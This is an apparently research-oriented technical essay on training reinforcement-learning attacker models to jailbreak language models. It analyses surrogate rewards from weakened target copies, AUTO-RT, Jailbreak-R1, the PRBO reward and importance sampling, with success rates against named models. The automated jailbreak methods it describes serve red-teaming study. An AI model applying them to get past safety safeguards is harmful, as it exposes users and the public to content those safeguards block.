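An attacker can find the right best attack and still produce the others in the wrong proportions. Reward alone doesn't determine what those proportions should be. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker that repeats one successful prompt earns as much under a pass-or-fail reward as one that spreads its attempts over all the successful prompts. If one prompt has a slightly higher average reward than the rest, the attacker maximizes reward by writing only that prompt. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), even perfect exploration wouldn't prevent this collapse, because the objective itself causes it.

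Many training methods therefore include a KL penalty, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. If π₀(*x*) is the starting attacker's probability of writing prompt *x* and π(*x*) is the trained attacker's, the KL divergence is the average of log[π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)] over the trained attacker's prompts. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps the attacker closer to its starting point. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another can't improve the total, so *R*(*x*) − β log[π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)] must be the same for every prompt. Solving for π gives the standard result, for which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof:

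π(*x*) is proportional to π₀(*x*) exp(*R*(*x*)/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this to compare any two outputs. Training multiplies the starting odds between them by exp(Δ*R*/β), where Δ*R* is the difference in their rewards. Substituting the combined reward *p* + λ*p*′ splits the multiplier in two:

exp(Δ*p*/β) × exp(λΔ*p*′/β)

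The formula for the odds is already published, but the substitution is new. The left factor comes from the real target and the right factor from the surrogate. Suppose two attacks work equally well on the real target, but one succeeds 50 percentage points more often on the surrogate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the surrogate multiplies the odds in favour of that attack by exp(5), or about 148.

For attacks A and B, the real target multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4, and the copy multiplies the odds of B over A by about 90. If the starting attacker wrote A ten times as often as B, training on the real target alone would ideally raise that ratio to 74. With the copy added, the trained attacker would write B about 1.2 times as often as A.

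A weight small enough to protect the best attack can still distort the proportions, because the factor by which the surrogate changes the odds depends on λ/β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. With that value and λ = 0.01, the same 50-point difference on the copy again changes the odds by a factor of 148, although the loss bound is only half a percentage point. To keep the surrogate from changing any odds by more than a factor of two, λ must be below about 0.69β.

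### Where the proportions survive

The surrogate is much less harmful when prompts either always work or always fail and nesting holds. All attacks that work on the real target then earn 1 + λ. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that outputs with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other whatever the value of β, so at the optimum the surrogate doesn't change the proportions among these attacks. The surrogate can even make these attacks more common overall. Suppose one in a million of the starting attacker's prompts works on both models and one in a hundred works only on the surrogate. With β = 0.1, about 2% of the prompts from an optimal attacker trained on the real target alone work on that target. Adding the surrogate with λ = 1 raises this to about 69%.

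This protection is lost when success rates vary between attacks. The next table uses the earlier invented example, in which role-play succeeds in 2% of attempts on the real target and 90% on the copy, false authority in 6% and 60%, and disguised text in 4% and 0%. Each row after the first gives the ideal result for the stated reward.

| Reward | Role-play | False authority | Disguised text | Plain requests | Success on real target |
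|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| Real target only, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 0.04% |
| Real target only, β = 0.01 | 0.8% | 41.9% | 5.7% | 51.6% | 2.8% |
| Both models, λ = 1, β = 0.1 | 88.9% | 6.6% | 0.01% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

With β = 0.1, the real target's rewards are too small to move the attacker far from its starting point. Adding the copy raises the success rate more than fiftyfold, but the attacker then uses mostly role-play, the weakest family on the real target. Disguised text falls to about one prompt in 7,500. Lowering β to 0.01 and training on the real target alone gives a better success rate and ranks the families correctly. In practice, the attacker might never reach that result, because at first almost every group contains only failures.

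Real training can also depart from these ideal results because the formula allows any distribution over prompts, while a language model can represent only some of them. Dymetman gives an example with three valid outputs and two invalid ones. One candidate model produces valid outputs 93% of the time and stays close to the starting model's proportions among them. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single output. When β is small enough, training selects the second model because it is valid more often. An attacker could lose variety this way even if the surrogate left the ideal proportions intact.

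GRPO's objective also differs from the one behind the formula. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation gives the KL penalty less effective weight as a model's output becomes more concentrated. A surrogate could then shift the odds by more than the stated β suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some versions of GRPO may have used a different KL penalty by accident. That penalty leads to a different formula, although outputs with equal rewards still keep their starting odds. The factor of 148 therefore illustrates scale and does not predict the result of a particular training run.

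A drawback of keeping the starting odds is that an attack family the starting attacker rarely writes stays rare relative to other families that work equally well. To address this, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which replaces the reward of every output above a quality threshold with one that compensates for how often the starting model writes it. In the ideal case, all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. In their experiments on language models and on models that generate chemical structures, this improved both quality and diversity. If red-teamers applied the threshold to success on the real target alone, the replacement would remove the surrogate's influence among attacks that reliably work there, but not for attacks that the attacker hasn't yet tried.

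## What happened when a weakened model's verdict was added to the reward?

Liu and colleagues tested their attack method, AUTO-RT, on 16 open-weight models. Its reward adds a weakened copy's verdict to the real target's and gives both the same weight (λ = 1). They also trained attackers without the copy. Comparing the attackers trained with and without it shows how much the copy raised the success rate and whether it made the attacker's strategies more alike.

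### How AUTO-RT works

AUTO-RT splits the attacker into two models. A strategy generator writes a strategy, which is a general instruction for rewording requests, without seeing any particular request. A rephraser applies the strategy to each harmful request. Both models are copies of Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and PPO training changes only the generator. A strategy has to work on many requests to score well, so it is closer to a family of attacks than to a single prompt.

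The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of prohibited requests. Liu and colleagues trained on half of them and tested on the other half, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 as the judge. Each run could sample up to 9,000 strategies.

The generator has to follow two rules. Each new strategy must differ from earlier ones, and the reworded request must keep its original meaning. If an attempt breaks either rule, AUTO-RT penalizes it and ends it before the target answers the prompt. If it passes both, the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so the attacker gains nothing by making an acceptable strategy more unusual. Liu and colleagues call this early-terminated exploration, and it is meant to keep the two rules from dominating the reward when successes are rare.

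Liu and colleagues made the weakened copy by fine-tuning the target on harmful answers collected from Alpaca, another early open model. A prompt that passes the gates scores 0 if the copy refuses (even if the real target complies), 1 if only the copy complies, and 2 if both comply.

Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of copy can change which strategy is optimal, because this reward isn't potential-based. A copy that is too similar to the target refuses nearly everything and adds little signal, while one that is too weak rewards strategies that have little to do with the target.

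### Choosing the copy with First Inverse Rate

Liu and colleagues choose between copies of a model by looking for prompts that stop working as the model gets weaker. They fine-tune the copies on increasing amounts of harmful data, send each copy the same attack prompts, and record 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If weakening only removed refusals, a prompt's result would never return to 0 after reaching 1.

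A 1 in the row is called an inverse if it is greater than "any" of the later entries. "Any" presumably means "at least one", because if it meant "all", a row could hold only one inverse and there would be no need to look for the first. A model's First Inverse Rate is the share of prompts whose first inverse occurs at that model. The tester picks the last copy before the rate rises sharply.

The next table shows five invented prompts on a real target and five copies, from least to most weakened.

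| Prompt | Real target | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | First inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Real target |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Copy 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Copy 3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| First Inverse Rate | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | |

The rate jumps at copy 3, so the tester would train with copy 2. But copy 2 refuses prompt B, the only prompt that works on the real target, so B would score zero instead of the 2 it would have scored with copy 1.

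The first inverse always falls on the first model where the prompt works, provided the prompt fails on a weaker one. Prompts C and D both count towards copy 3, where they first work, even though C stops working on copy 4 and D on copy 5. A jump therefore shows where unstable successes begin, which may be well before the copy that has lost an ability.

Liu and colleagues think a jump occurs when harmful training data has started to disrupt a copy's ability to generate text, making its behaviour inconsistent. The rate can plausibly detect this, but it also counts inverses that arise by chance. If a prompt succeeds half the time on each of six models, independently, only 7 of the 64 equally likely patterns of success and failure have no inverse. So 89% of such prompts would have an inverse even if weakening had done no damage.

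The rate also misses the two kinds of distortion that matter most here, target-only attacks and wrong rankings. The real target's own rate would reveal some target-only attacks, since it counts prompts that work on the target and fail on at least one copy. But if the target refuses every prompt in the test, its rate is zero, even if other prompts would work on it and fail on the copies. The rate misses wrong rankings because a copy that complies with everything produces no inverses. Such a copy passes the test perfectly, although it gives a good disguise and a plain request the same result.

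Liu and colleagues tested their rule on six targets, with six copies of each, labelled M1 to M6. The attacker did best when it trained with the last copy before the jump. Later copies complied with more attacks, but training with them did not further raise the attacker's success on the real target. This is good evidence that the choice of copy affects the result and that training with a weaker copy is not always better.

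It is less clear why the extra weakening didn't help. It may have damaged the copy, or made it comply so readily that it no longer separates good strategies from bad ones. Testers could tell which by checking whether the weakest copies still answer harmless questions well. The rule also has no numerical threshold, so testers have to judge by eye what counts as a jump.

### What the copy added to the success rate

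The 16 targets had between 2 and 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues measured each strategy's success rate on the test requests, with one attempt per request, and averaged it over the 100 best strategies, so the scores describe an attacker's best finds rather than its typical attempt. AUTO-RT scored highest on 13 of the 16 targets. It lost to simpler methods on Mistral 7B and R2D2, and on Gemma 2 9B it lost to plain reinforcement learning by 0.05 percentage points. Liu and colleagues picked the 100 best strategies by their results on the same test requests, which inflates every method's score, and probably inflates it most for methods whose results vary widely.

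Liu and colleagues report a gain in success of "up to 16.63%" in the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. But in their January 2025 results, 16.63 percentage points is the average gain over plain reinforcement learning, and the largest is 42 points, on Gemma 2 2B. In the later abstract, they also replace early termination with "Dynamic Strategy Pruning", which drops redundant strategies early.

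In the January 2025 version, Liu and colleagues also tested early termination and the copy's verdict separately. This table shows their results, averaged over the 16 targets. Similarity measures how close all pairs of strategies are in meaning, so a higher number means less variety. For the last column, they defended each target against the strategies from the first round and then attacked it again.

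| Training | Success rate | Similarity of strategies | Success after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21.8% | 0.57 | 16.0% |
| With early termination | 24.7% | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| With the copy's verdict | 29.2% | 0.61 | 38.3% |
| With both (AUTO-RT) | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

Adding the copy's verdict alone raised success on 15 of the 16 targets and lowered it slightly on Gemma 2 9B, where plain reinforcement learning already reached 44.85%. Success rose from 6.15% to 25.30% on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.50% to 8.20% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 14.55% to 14.60% on Llama 3 8B. The two techniques together added 16.6 points, more than the sum of their separate effects.

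Liu and colleagues also attacked two larger models, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, as if they had no access to the weights. They weakened the copies with prompts instead of fine-tuning. AUTO-RT reached 14.88% and 14.47%, against 4.99% and 4.53% for plain reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not test the copy's contribution separately on these models.

A surrogate reward can also lower the attacker's success rate when the real reward is already frequent enough. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with a graded one, which measured how closely the target's response matched a reference answer from a Vicuna model without safety training. The graded reward did slightly better on two small Llama models, although the confidence intervals overlapped. But it reduced the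 success rate from 63.1% to 46.4% on Qwen3-4B and from 59.2% to 49.4% on Tiny-aya. Once the researchers put safety classifiers around the targets, the graded reward did better in every combination of target and classifier.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that frequent feedback helps against stronger defences, but that an inaccurate surrogate hinders attacks on easier targets. Their surrogate was a set of reference answers, not a weakened copy of the target, so the result supports AUTO-RT's pattern only indirectly. AUTO-RT's weakened copy barely reduced success even on easy targets, perhaps because it started out as the same model as the target.

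### Did the strategies become more alike?

When only the weakened copy's verdict was added to the reward, strategies grew more similar on 11 of the 16 targets, less similar on three, and stayed the same on two. In Liu and colleagues' main table, which covers ten targets, similarity rose on seven. They write that both techniques improved variety, but their figures mostly show variety falling when the copy's verdict was used alone.

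The rise in similarity is what one would expect if the copy favoured some strategies over others. It doesn't seem to be simply a side effect of higher success. Similarity rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 on Gemma 2 2B, where success rose most, but from 0.57 to 0.68 on Yi 9B, where success rose by about four points.

But the effect disappears when early termination is also used. Adding the copy's verdict to an attacker that already has early termination raised similarity on six targets, lowered it on six and left it unchanged on four, while average success rose by almost 14 points. This is likely because early termination stops the generator from collecting reward for repeating a strategy that the copy's verdict rewards. Testers may therefore be able to prevent the narrowing easily, at least as far as this measure can detect it.

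The measure is weak for this purpose. It compares the wording of the strategies, so it could count two descriptions of the same trick as different. It also can't show which families are missing, or whether their proportions match the real target's weaknesses. An attacker could keep its similarity at 0.52 while replacing every strategy that works on the target with one that works on the copy. Liu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs for these figures, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise. A fixed set of jailbreak templates written by people scored 0.36 on the same measure.

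Adding the copy's verdict to the reward raised the attacker's success after a defence on all 16 targets, including from 3.43% to 43.55% on Gemma 2 2B. This seems to count against narrowing, because an attacker with only a few strategies should do badly once the developer has blocked them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward from the copy is crucial for finding new strategies after a defence.

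Early termination alone, which doesn't use a weakened model, produced the same average improvement as adding the weakened model's verdict to the reward. Combining the two gave no further average improvement.

Oddly, with the copy's verdict alone, the attacker did better in the second round, after the defence, than before it on 14 of the 16 targets. With early termination alone, success on Gemma 2 2B rose from 7.38% to 47.51%. A defence should make a target harder to attack, so reusing the strategies that survived can't explain these gains. The attacker may have benefited from further training, or the defence may have made the model easier to attack in other ways. The January 2025 version doesn't describe how the defence worked, so it's hard to treat these numbers as a measure of variety.

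Liu and colleagues divided each run into nine stages of 1,000 strategies each and found that the success rate varied more within a stage for AUTO-RT than for plain reinforcement learning. They take this as a sign of broader exploration, but good and bad versions of a single strategy could produce the same spread.

The ablation gives moderate evidence that adding the weakened model's verdict to the reward narrows the attacker's range of strategies when nothing else enforces variety, but little evidence of narrowing when something else does. It doesn't show whether either attacker found the right strategies for the real target.

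### The exception on R2D2

On R2D2, a hardened version of Zephyr 7B, AUTO-RT did less than half as well as few-shot sampling, which only prompts an untrained attacker with examples. The full set of results helps show whether the weakened copy caused this gap.

| Attacker | Success on R2D2 | Similarity of strategies | Success after a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot sampling | 27.18% | 0.71 | 10.45% |
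| Imitation of successful strategies | 24.24% | 0.82 | 8.95% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 8.60% | 0.59 | 4.33% |
| With early termination | 9.07% | 0.57 | 41.09% |
| With the copy's verdict | 9.80% | 0.63 | 39.11% |
| AUTO-RT | 12.45% | 0.50 | 41.78% |

All four attackers that used reinforcement learning did poorly, and the two that used the copy did slightly better than their counterparts without it. If the copy had steered the attacker away from R2D2's weaknesses, adding it should have lowered success. The imitation method collected strategies that worked and then fine-tuned an attacker on them. Its high score suggests that a Vicuna model could produce good strategies and that reinforcement learning failed to find or keep them.

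This doesn't rule out the copy as part of the cause. The copy may refuse the strategies from few-shot sampling, in which case AUTO-RT's reward would have pushed the generator away from them while helping it with others. Testers could check by running those strategies on the copy. If they worked, the reward would have favoured them and the problem would lie in the search. If they failed, R2D2 would be a clear case of attacks that work only on the target.

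Liu and colleagues attribute AUTO-RT's low score to the effectiveness of R2D2's defences. That can't be the whole explanation, because few-shot sampling faced the same defences and did better. Few-shot sampling's strategies were also more alike than AUTO-RT's, and it lost most of its success after a defence, as one would expect if it had found one large weakness that developers could then repair. AUTO-RT's more varied strategies missed most of that weakness.

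The R2D2 result shows that an attacker can beat plain reinforcement learning, produce more varied strategies, and still miss attacks that a much simpler method finds. Without the few-shot comparison, the result would have looked like an improvement from 8.60% to 12.45%. One target isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

### Training only on weakened copies

*Jailbreak-R1* (June 2025) describes an attacker that never attacks its real target during its main training. All of its reward for successful attacks comes from weakened copies of that target. The researchers built the attacker by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three stages.

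The first stage, a cold start, gives the attacker some knowledge of jailbreaks. The researchers filtered an existing collection of jailbreak prompts down to 2,000 varied examples, had the attacker write its own versions with a short plan before each one, and fine-tuned it on the results. The second stage trains the attacker with GRPO on 1,000 requests, without a target model. The attacker is rewarded for prompts that still make the original request and that differ from the others in the same group.

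In the third stage, the attacker trained on 5,000 requests against three weakened copies, from weakest to strongest. The researchers made the copies by fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples for three, two and one passes, respectively. The stage therefore ended on a weakened model, whereas some curricula end on the real target. A successful prompt earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the rest of its group, and a failed prompt earned nothing.

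Even when every attempt in a group succeeds, the attempts differ in their variety bonus, so training on a copy that complies with everything pushes the attacker towards varied prompts. The attacker still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Each group held only six prompts, so at a success rate of one in a hundred, about 94% of groups would contain no success.

The finished attacker succeeded on an average of about 65% of requests across eight models, compared with 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competing method. The researchers don't state how many attempts these success rates allow, though they allowed up to five when measuring how many attempts a success took. The attacker also scored highest for variety on every model, between 0.956 and 0.987. So an attacker trained on weakened copies can still produce varied prompts.

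Much of that variety seems to come from the cold start. A second attacker that skipped it averaged 56% success and scored between 0.837 and 0.882 for variety, below AutoDAN-Turbo. This fits the earlier result that training under a KL penalty multiplies the odds the attacker started with, so an attacker that already writes many kinds of jailbreak has more variety to keep.

The training itself worked in the opposite direction. The researchers report that, overall, the stages made their attackers more successful but less varied, even though the reward included a variety bonus. They can't separate the effect of the copies from reinforcement learning's general tendency to narrow, because they don't report the variety of an attacker trained directly on an unweakened target. When they tried training one that way, the reward never rose steadily, whereas with the three copies it did. This shows that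 the copies made learning easier, but not how much of the learning was useful, since an attacker can improve against a weakened model without improving against the real one.

The eight models in the evaluation included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, which their developers have since replaced. The attacker succeeded on 36% of requests with Claude 3.5, the hardest of the eight, and on 89.5% with Vicuna-7B. Surrogates are needed when attacks on the target rarely succeed, and most of these models were much easier to attack than that. The same limitation applies to part of AUTO-RT's set of targets. HarmBench requests with no jailbreak succeeded 48.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, but only 0.45% on Llama 2 7B.

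The researchers also gave the finished attacker a little extra training on one unweakened model, Llama 2 7B. This raised its success rate against that model by 3.8% and also helped against Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, but lowered the rate against Llama 3 8B by 4.3%. They conclude that vulnerabilities are specific to each model. The changes are small and come from limited training. The researchers report only success rates, so it's unclear whether the attacker learned new strategies for Llama 2 or used some of its old ones more often.

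## Can the surrogate's influence be corrected by probability weighting?

AUTO-RT gives a prompt the same credit for beating the weakened copy whether the real target would write a similar answer often or almost never. Testers can instead give less credit when the real target is less likely to produce the copy's answer. *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (Chowdhury, Schwettmann et al., 2025) proposes a reward of this kind, called the propensity bound (PRBO). *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) presents it as a way to get a smoother reward for very rare behaviours.

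### How the propensity bound works

The attacker writes a prompt *x*. A copy of the target, weakened or steered towards the behaviour, writes an answer *y*, and the judge gives it a score *S*. Testers then run the finished answer through both models to read off how likely each was to write it. If *p*(*y*|*x*) is the real target's probability and *q*(*y*|*x*) the copy's, the reward is

λ*S* + log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *q*(*y*|*x*)

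The logarithms are natural, and λ sets the weight of the score relative to the correction. An answer that is equally likely on both models gets no correction. One that is a thousand times less likely on the real target loses ln 1000, or about 6.9.

The word "bound" refers to a guarantee that takes two steps to derive. First, an average over the target's answers can be rewritten as a weighted average over the copy's:

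E_*p*[exp(λ*S*)] = E_*q*[(*p*/*q*) exp(λ*S*)]

Second, Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Therefore

log E_*p*[exp(λ*S*)] ≥ E_*q*[λ*S* + log *p* − log *q*]

The right side is the average PRBO reward. The first step assumes that the copy can generate every answer the target can. If it can't, the true left side is larger than the weighted average, so the inequality still holds.

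Burzyński and colleagues scored a perfect answer 0 and a worthless one −100. If every answer gets one of these two scores, exp(λ*S*) is either 1 or practically zero, and the left side is almost exactly the logarithm of the prompt's success rate on the real target. An average reward of −6.9 then guarantees a success rate of at least about one in a thousand. So an attack that works only on the surrogate can't keep a high average reward, but a prompt with a low average reward may still work on the real target.

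How much the bound misses depends on a third distribution, *p**, which is the target's own answers reweighted by exp(λ*S*). With pass-or-fail scores, *p** contains just the target's successful answers, in the target's own proportions. Substituting it into the formula gives

average PRBO reward = log E_*p*[exp(λ*S*)] − KL(*q* ‖ *p**)

*LVM primer* (2020) derives the same identity for the "evidence lower bound" used in statistics. If the KL divergence is the same for every prompt, PRBO ranks prompts exactly as the real target would. If it varies, PRBO favours prompts that make the copy answer in the target's style. This effect could be large. Under the earlier formula for an attacker's ideal odds, one extra unit of divergence cuts a prompt's odds by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, at β = 0.1, the value Burzyński and colleagues used for PRBO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would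 soften this.

### Three prompts with the same score

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the copy always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and the judge marks its answers to three prompts as perfect. The surrogate's score is therefore the same for all three. On the real target, the first two prompts succeed only when the target writes the copy's answer. The third succeeds 30% of the time, nearly always with an answer worded differently from the copy's.

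| Prompt | Target's probability of the copy's answer | Success rate on the target | PRBO reward | Log of success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | −13.8 | 0 |
| Second | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | −6.9 | −6.9 | 0 |
| Third | 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | −20.7 | −1.2 | 19.5 |

The correction rightly ranks the second prompt above the first, by 6.9, but it ranks the third prompt last even though that prompt works 300 times as often as the second. Because AUTO-RT also samples the real target, its cruder sum would rank the third prompt first, with an average of 1.3 against barely more than 1 for the others.

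With a copy this predictable, PRBO rewards prompts for making one fixed answer more likely. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward in an earlier method. A real copy varies its wording, which helps only if some of its answers resemble the target's. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tilts a model's word choices towards a behaviour, and reports that the resulting answers were specific to each model and transferred poorly when scored under other models. Those were separate models. A lightly weakened copy should write more like its original, so the problem is likely to be worse when the surrogate is a different, weaker model.

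### Letting the real target answer too

Chowdhury and colleagues later added a second answer, written by the real target itself. This answer needs no correction, because the model that wrote it and the model being tested are the same. The combined reward takes the better of the two results and subtracts log 2:

max(PRBO reward of the copy's answer, λ*S* of the target's answer) − log 2

Subtracting log 2 keeps the reward a valid lower bound. Each answer gives an unbiased estimate of E_*p*[exp(λ*S*)], so the average of the two estimates is also unbiased. Half of the larger estimate can't exceed that average, and halving a number subtracts log 2 from its logarithm. The subtraction doesn't affect training if it applies to every prompt, because GRPO cancels any constant.

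The combined reward raises the third prompt's score, but not enough to pass the first two. The target's own answer succeeds 30% of the time, and otherwise the reward falls back to the copy's −20.7. The average is −15.2, compared with −14.5 for the first prompt and −7.6 for the second. The third prompt would have to succeed more than two thirds of the time to overtake the second.

Sampling more answers from the target would correct the ranking of the prompts. By the same argument, a tester can take the best of 16 target answers and one copy answer, with a penalty of log 17. The three prompts then average −16.6, −9.6 and −2.9, so the third ranks first. This extension is a new derivation, not a published result. It multiplies the computation needed for every attempt and helps only with prompts that already work on the real target fairly often.

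### Weighting without the logarithm

PRBO's bias toward the copy's style comes from averaging logarithms, so it doesn't shrink as testers draw more answers from the copy. Averaging the weights themselves, which is called importance sampling, avoids this bias. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model answers a fixed prompt harmfully. They sampled answers from a steered copy, gave each harmful answer a weight of *p*/*q* and each harmless one zero, and averaged the weights. This average is unbiased as long as the copy can write every answer the target can.

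Such estimates are worthwhile because many requests can produce harmful answers, even if rarely. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples. Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

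The researchers put much of their work into keeping the copy close to the target. They could mix the copy's probabilities with the target's at each token, or have the copy write only the opening and the target write the rest. The best possible copy would produce the target's harmful answers in the same proportions as the target does, which would also close PRBO's gap. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a model trained to sample from a distribution of this kind. For red-teaming, the match would have to hold for every new prompt the attacker invents.

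An unbiased estimate from a single batch can still be far off. Suppose the copy now answers the third prompt in the target's wording once in a thousand times. That answer gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.001 = 300, which makes the long-run average correct. But a batch of 64 answers has only a 6% chance of containing it, and without it the estimate is close to zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

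They also warn that training the copy to make a rare event common can concentrate on a few easily found ways of producing it, causing mode collapse in the surrogate before the attacker has learned anything. Their method adjusts the copy's weights while monitoring how many samples really contribute to the estimate, and pulls the copy back towards the original when that number falls. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Those events concerned the presence of particular tokens, and the largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, so the gain may not carry over to long jailbroken answers.

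Taking the logarithm does help when training an attacker. Without it, if one prompt in a group has a weight of 10⁻³ and the other 63 have weights between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, GRPO treats the group almost as one success and 63 identical failures. Logarithms keep the differences among the 63, which training depends on when no prompt works yet.

### The access it needs and the first results

To compute PRBO, testers need answers from a weakened or steered copy of the target and the probability the real target assigns to each token of those answers. In practice, they need either the target's weights or an interface that scores user-supplied text and allows some form of steering.

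The first study targeted the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to *3b1b Talent*, a page about research groups by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Transluce trained attackers to write realistic prompts for behaviours described in ordinary language. The attackers found previously unknown behaviours, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. Schwettmann described a Qwen model doing this with a simulated user who was anxious and depressed.

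These discoveries are good evidence that PRBO can lead an attacker to real weaknesses. We can learn little about distortion from them, since a list of discovered behaviours doesn't show which prompts the reward ranked too low. Schwettmann also noted that the attackers learn which situations might trigger a behaviour, but not how likely those situations are in real use.

### Why the tuning matters so much

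Burzyński and colleagues tested 17 PRBO settings on one hazardous-chemistry request, with Gemma 4 31B as the real target and a copy with weakened refusals as the surrogate. They varied λ from 0.9 to 2.5 and compared the original reward with the combined one. They also tried Chowdhury and colleagues' threshold, which switches to the combined reward only when the target's own answer scores well enough.

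Only the combined reward with λ = 1.1 and no threshold worked well, producing an attacker that succeeded on 19.9% of single attempts. Raising λ to 1.3 reduced the success rate to 0.8%, and the other 15 settings produced no successes. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the best result may be partly due to luck.

Answer length may be part of the explanation, since Yang and colleagues point out that small differences at each token accumulate over a long text. If the target gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 0.9 times the probability the copy gives it, the correction is 1,000 × ln 0.9, or about −105. With λ = 1.1, a worthless answer loses 110. A perfect answer from the copy would therefore score barely higher than a worthless one that both models are equally likely to write, and with slightly larger differences it would score lower. Chowdhury and colleagues had capped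 the correction at 64 tokens, which would reduce it to about −7 in this example. The cap makes the reward easier to balance, but the guarantee then holds only if both models are equally likely to write the remaining text.

This could also explain why the threshold mattered. Without a threshold, the combined reward can never fall below −110 minus log 2, because the target's own answer always provides an alternative. With the threshold, or with the original reward, a serious attempt can score far below an attacker's refusal to write an attack. Many PRBO attackers were still refusing at the end of training. But refusals can't be the only cause of failure, because when Burzyński and colleagues first trained the attacker not to refuse, on another request, only one of three runs had any success. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 didn't produce a successful run either. The arithmetic also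 doesn't explain why higher values of λ failed, since they give the judge's score more weight.

The chosen setting also did poorly on other requests when the researchers trained a separate attacker for each. Of four hard requests to Gemma without reasoning, the attackers succeeded on only one. On that request, an average of 10% of single attempts succeeded across three runs, and nearly all of the successes came from one run.

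Some attackers got past the target's refusals but obtained incomplete answers. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the answers to three requests met at least one of six content criteria in 93%, 91% and 58% of attempts, but met all six in at most 0.1%. Direct training obtained complete answers to two of these requests in 86% and 91% of attempts, so the target was capable of giving them. PRBO may favor incomplete answers because the two models can differ on every extra detail. At λ = 1.1, an answer that scores 20 out of 100 loses 88 points of reward, less than the 105 that the perfect answer lost in the example above.

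PRBO did much better when one attacker trained on eight requests together. It then obtained complete answers to unseen requests in 60.0% of single attempts on Gemma and 62.8% on gpt-oss-120b, more than either direct training or a curriculum achieved. The easier requests may explain the improvement, because once the real target sometimes complies, its own answers enter the combined reward without correction and the attacker depends less on the surrogate.

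## Does finishing on the real target undo what was learned on the weak one?

AUTO-RT and PRBO keep a surrogate in the reward throughout training, whereas a curriculum over targets eventually drops it. The attacker trains on an easy target, then on harder ones, and finally on the real target. Because the last stage rewards only attacks that work on the real target, which is what the testers want, it should in principle correct whatever the earlier stages got wrong.

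The formula for an ideal attacker under a KL penalty supports this. It contains the starting attacker's probabilities and the current reward, but not the rewards from earlier stages. So if the penalty in the last stage still measures distance from the original attacker, training on weakened targets doesn't change that stage's optimum.

The attacker may never reach that optimum, because it learns only from the prompts it writes. If training on a weakened target has left it rarely writing a certain kind of attack, the last stage may never reward that attack, even if it works well on the real target. The result then depends on the earlier training as well as on the final reward.

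### When an attack becomes too rare to relearn

Suppose an attacker starts out writing prompts from two attack families equally often. Family A succeeds in 90% of attempts on the weakened target and 5% on the real one. Family B succeeds in 50% and 40%, respectively. By the earlier formula, ideal training on the weakened target with β at about 0.058 would reduce B to 0.1% of the attacker's prompts. Ideal training on the real target with the same β would produce more than 400 B prompts for every A prompt.

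The last stage starts with B at 0.1% of prompts. At that share, about 6% of groups of 64 contain a B prompt and 2.5% contain a successful one, while 96% contain a successful A prompt. The table shows how the chance of rediscovering B depends on how rare it has become. The last column covers 400 groups, the full length of Burzyński and colleagues' single-request runs, and assumes that B's share stays constant until its first success.

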